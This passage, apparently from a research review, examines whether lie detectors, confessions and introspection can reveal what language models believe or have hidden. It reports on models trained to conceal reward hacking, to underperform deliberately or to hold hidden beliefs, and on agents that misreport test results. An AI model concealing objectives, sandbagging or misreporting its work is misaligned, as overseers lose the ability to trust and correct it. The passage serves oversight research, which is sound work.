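The judge scored 82% partly because of this circularity. The researchers kept an answer only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, for example by stating that the user was female, so every labelled lie came with written evidence for a judge that reads reasoning. The same judge scored 53% on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

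A model's written reasoning does not always show what influenced its answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than half the time. Cooney and colleagues had also trained their models on examples of such reasoning, so the models might have been repeating a learned phrase.

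They therefore tested for the belief with unfamiliar tasks. One asked for a French translation in which the speaker's gender changes the form of the verb. On such tasks, the hidden-gender versions of the two original models used the gender they had been trained to assume in 60% and 78% of cases. The versions that underperformed in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as an interview puzzle. These results make it less likely that the models had merely learned a phrase, but they do not prove what a model believed each time it answered.

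The same problem affects earlier research. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password may have learned to do so without believing its answers are false, so a detector that finds no lie may be correct.

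Gates can often check work reports without determining what the agent believed. If the log shows two failed tests, the claim that all tests pass is false even if the agent believed it. The agent's belief matters more when a company wants to know whether the agent is likely to deceive it again.

### False confessions

A model may also confess to something it did not do. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. For each behaviour, it falsely confessed in 7 or 8 of its 40 answers. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed at most once per behaviour.

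Llama's answers also depended on the wording. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. The researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. The true answer for the trained version was "yes" to 11 of the questions. It answered "yes" to three of them, while the original Llama, which had no such objective, answered "yes" to four. Its admissions therefore could not be used to tell the two models apart.

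When most work reports are accurate, a gate that relies on a model's confessions can receive more false ones than genuine ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false and the model confesses to all of them. If it also confesses falsely on 20% of the 950 accurate reports, it raises 190 false alarms, and 21% of its confessions are genuine. At the Qwen models' highest false-confession rate, 2.5%, there would be about 24 false alarms, and 68% of confessions would be genuine. These rates come from questions about a model's general behaviour, so developers would have to measure the rate for work reports separately.

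### Whether models can observe themselves

Even an honest model can report only what it has access to. Researchers say a model has privileged access when its report depends on internal information that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of apparent self-knowledge that doesn't involve privileged access. A model can correctly report its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but another model can work out the temperature equally well by reading the same text.

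Some researchers change a model's internal activity while leaving the words the same, so the model can't get the answer from the text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), researchers disturbed the activity of eight open models at one of two sentences and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. At moderate strengths, the models also correctly answered questions about the sentences' topics, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

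This is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, repeated the test with nine sentences. The model OLMo 3 32B named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a later layer. A simple classifier that read the model's activity was right 99.1% of the time, and did better than chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that can report it may be unable to report less obvious facts, such as why it skipped a test.

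A model may also detect something unusual without identifying the cause as internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported the prompt's effect as a change to their internal activity, even when the instructions explained the difference.

When a model denies noticing a change in its own activity, the denial may be partly a habit from training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept such as "bread" into the activity of the model Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it noticed anything. It reported 10.8% of the insertions and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed the part of its activity that drives refusals, it reported 63.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.3%.

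The strongest positive result concerns choices, which are closer to what a work report describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other features. Each character had random preferences, but the model was never told them and learned only from examples of which option the character would choose.

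In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. They compared its answers with the weights that best explained its actual choices:

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the character's preferences | Correlation of self-report with actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was never trained to describe its preferences and could not have guessed them by common sense, because they were random, so the 0.83 is good evidence of self-knowledge. But the model already chose well at the earlier stage, when its self-reports were poor, so a model that does its task well may still describe itself inaccurately. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to point in the wrong direction.

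Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of accurate self-reports. They estimated which parts of the trained add-on mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. But the two groups' scores were too mixed to show reliably whether any single model's report is accurate. The preferences were also much simpler than the reasons for an agent's actions in a long task.

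Developers can instead train a model to describe behaviour that it would not otherwise report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. An investigating agent with the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

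The add-on also produces false reports. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses on two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of its responses on models with other hidden faults. Such a mention therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.
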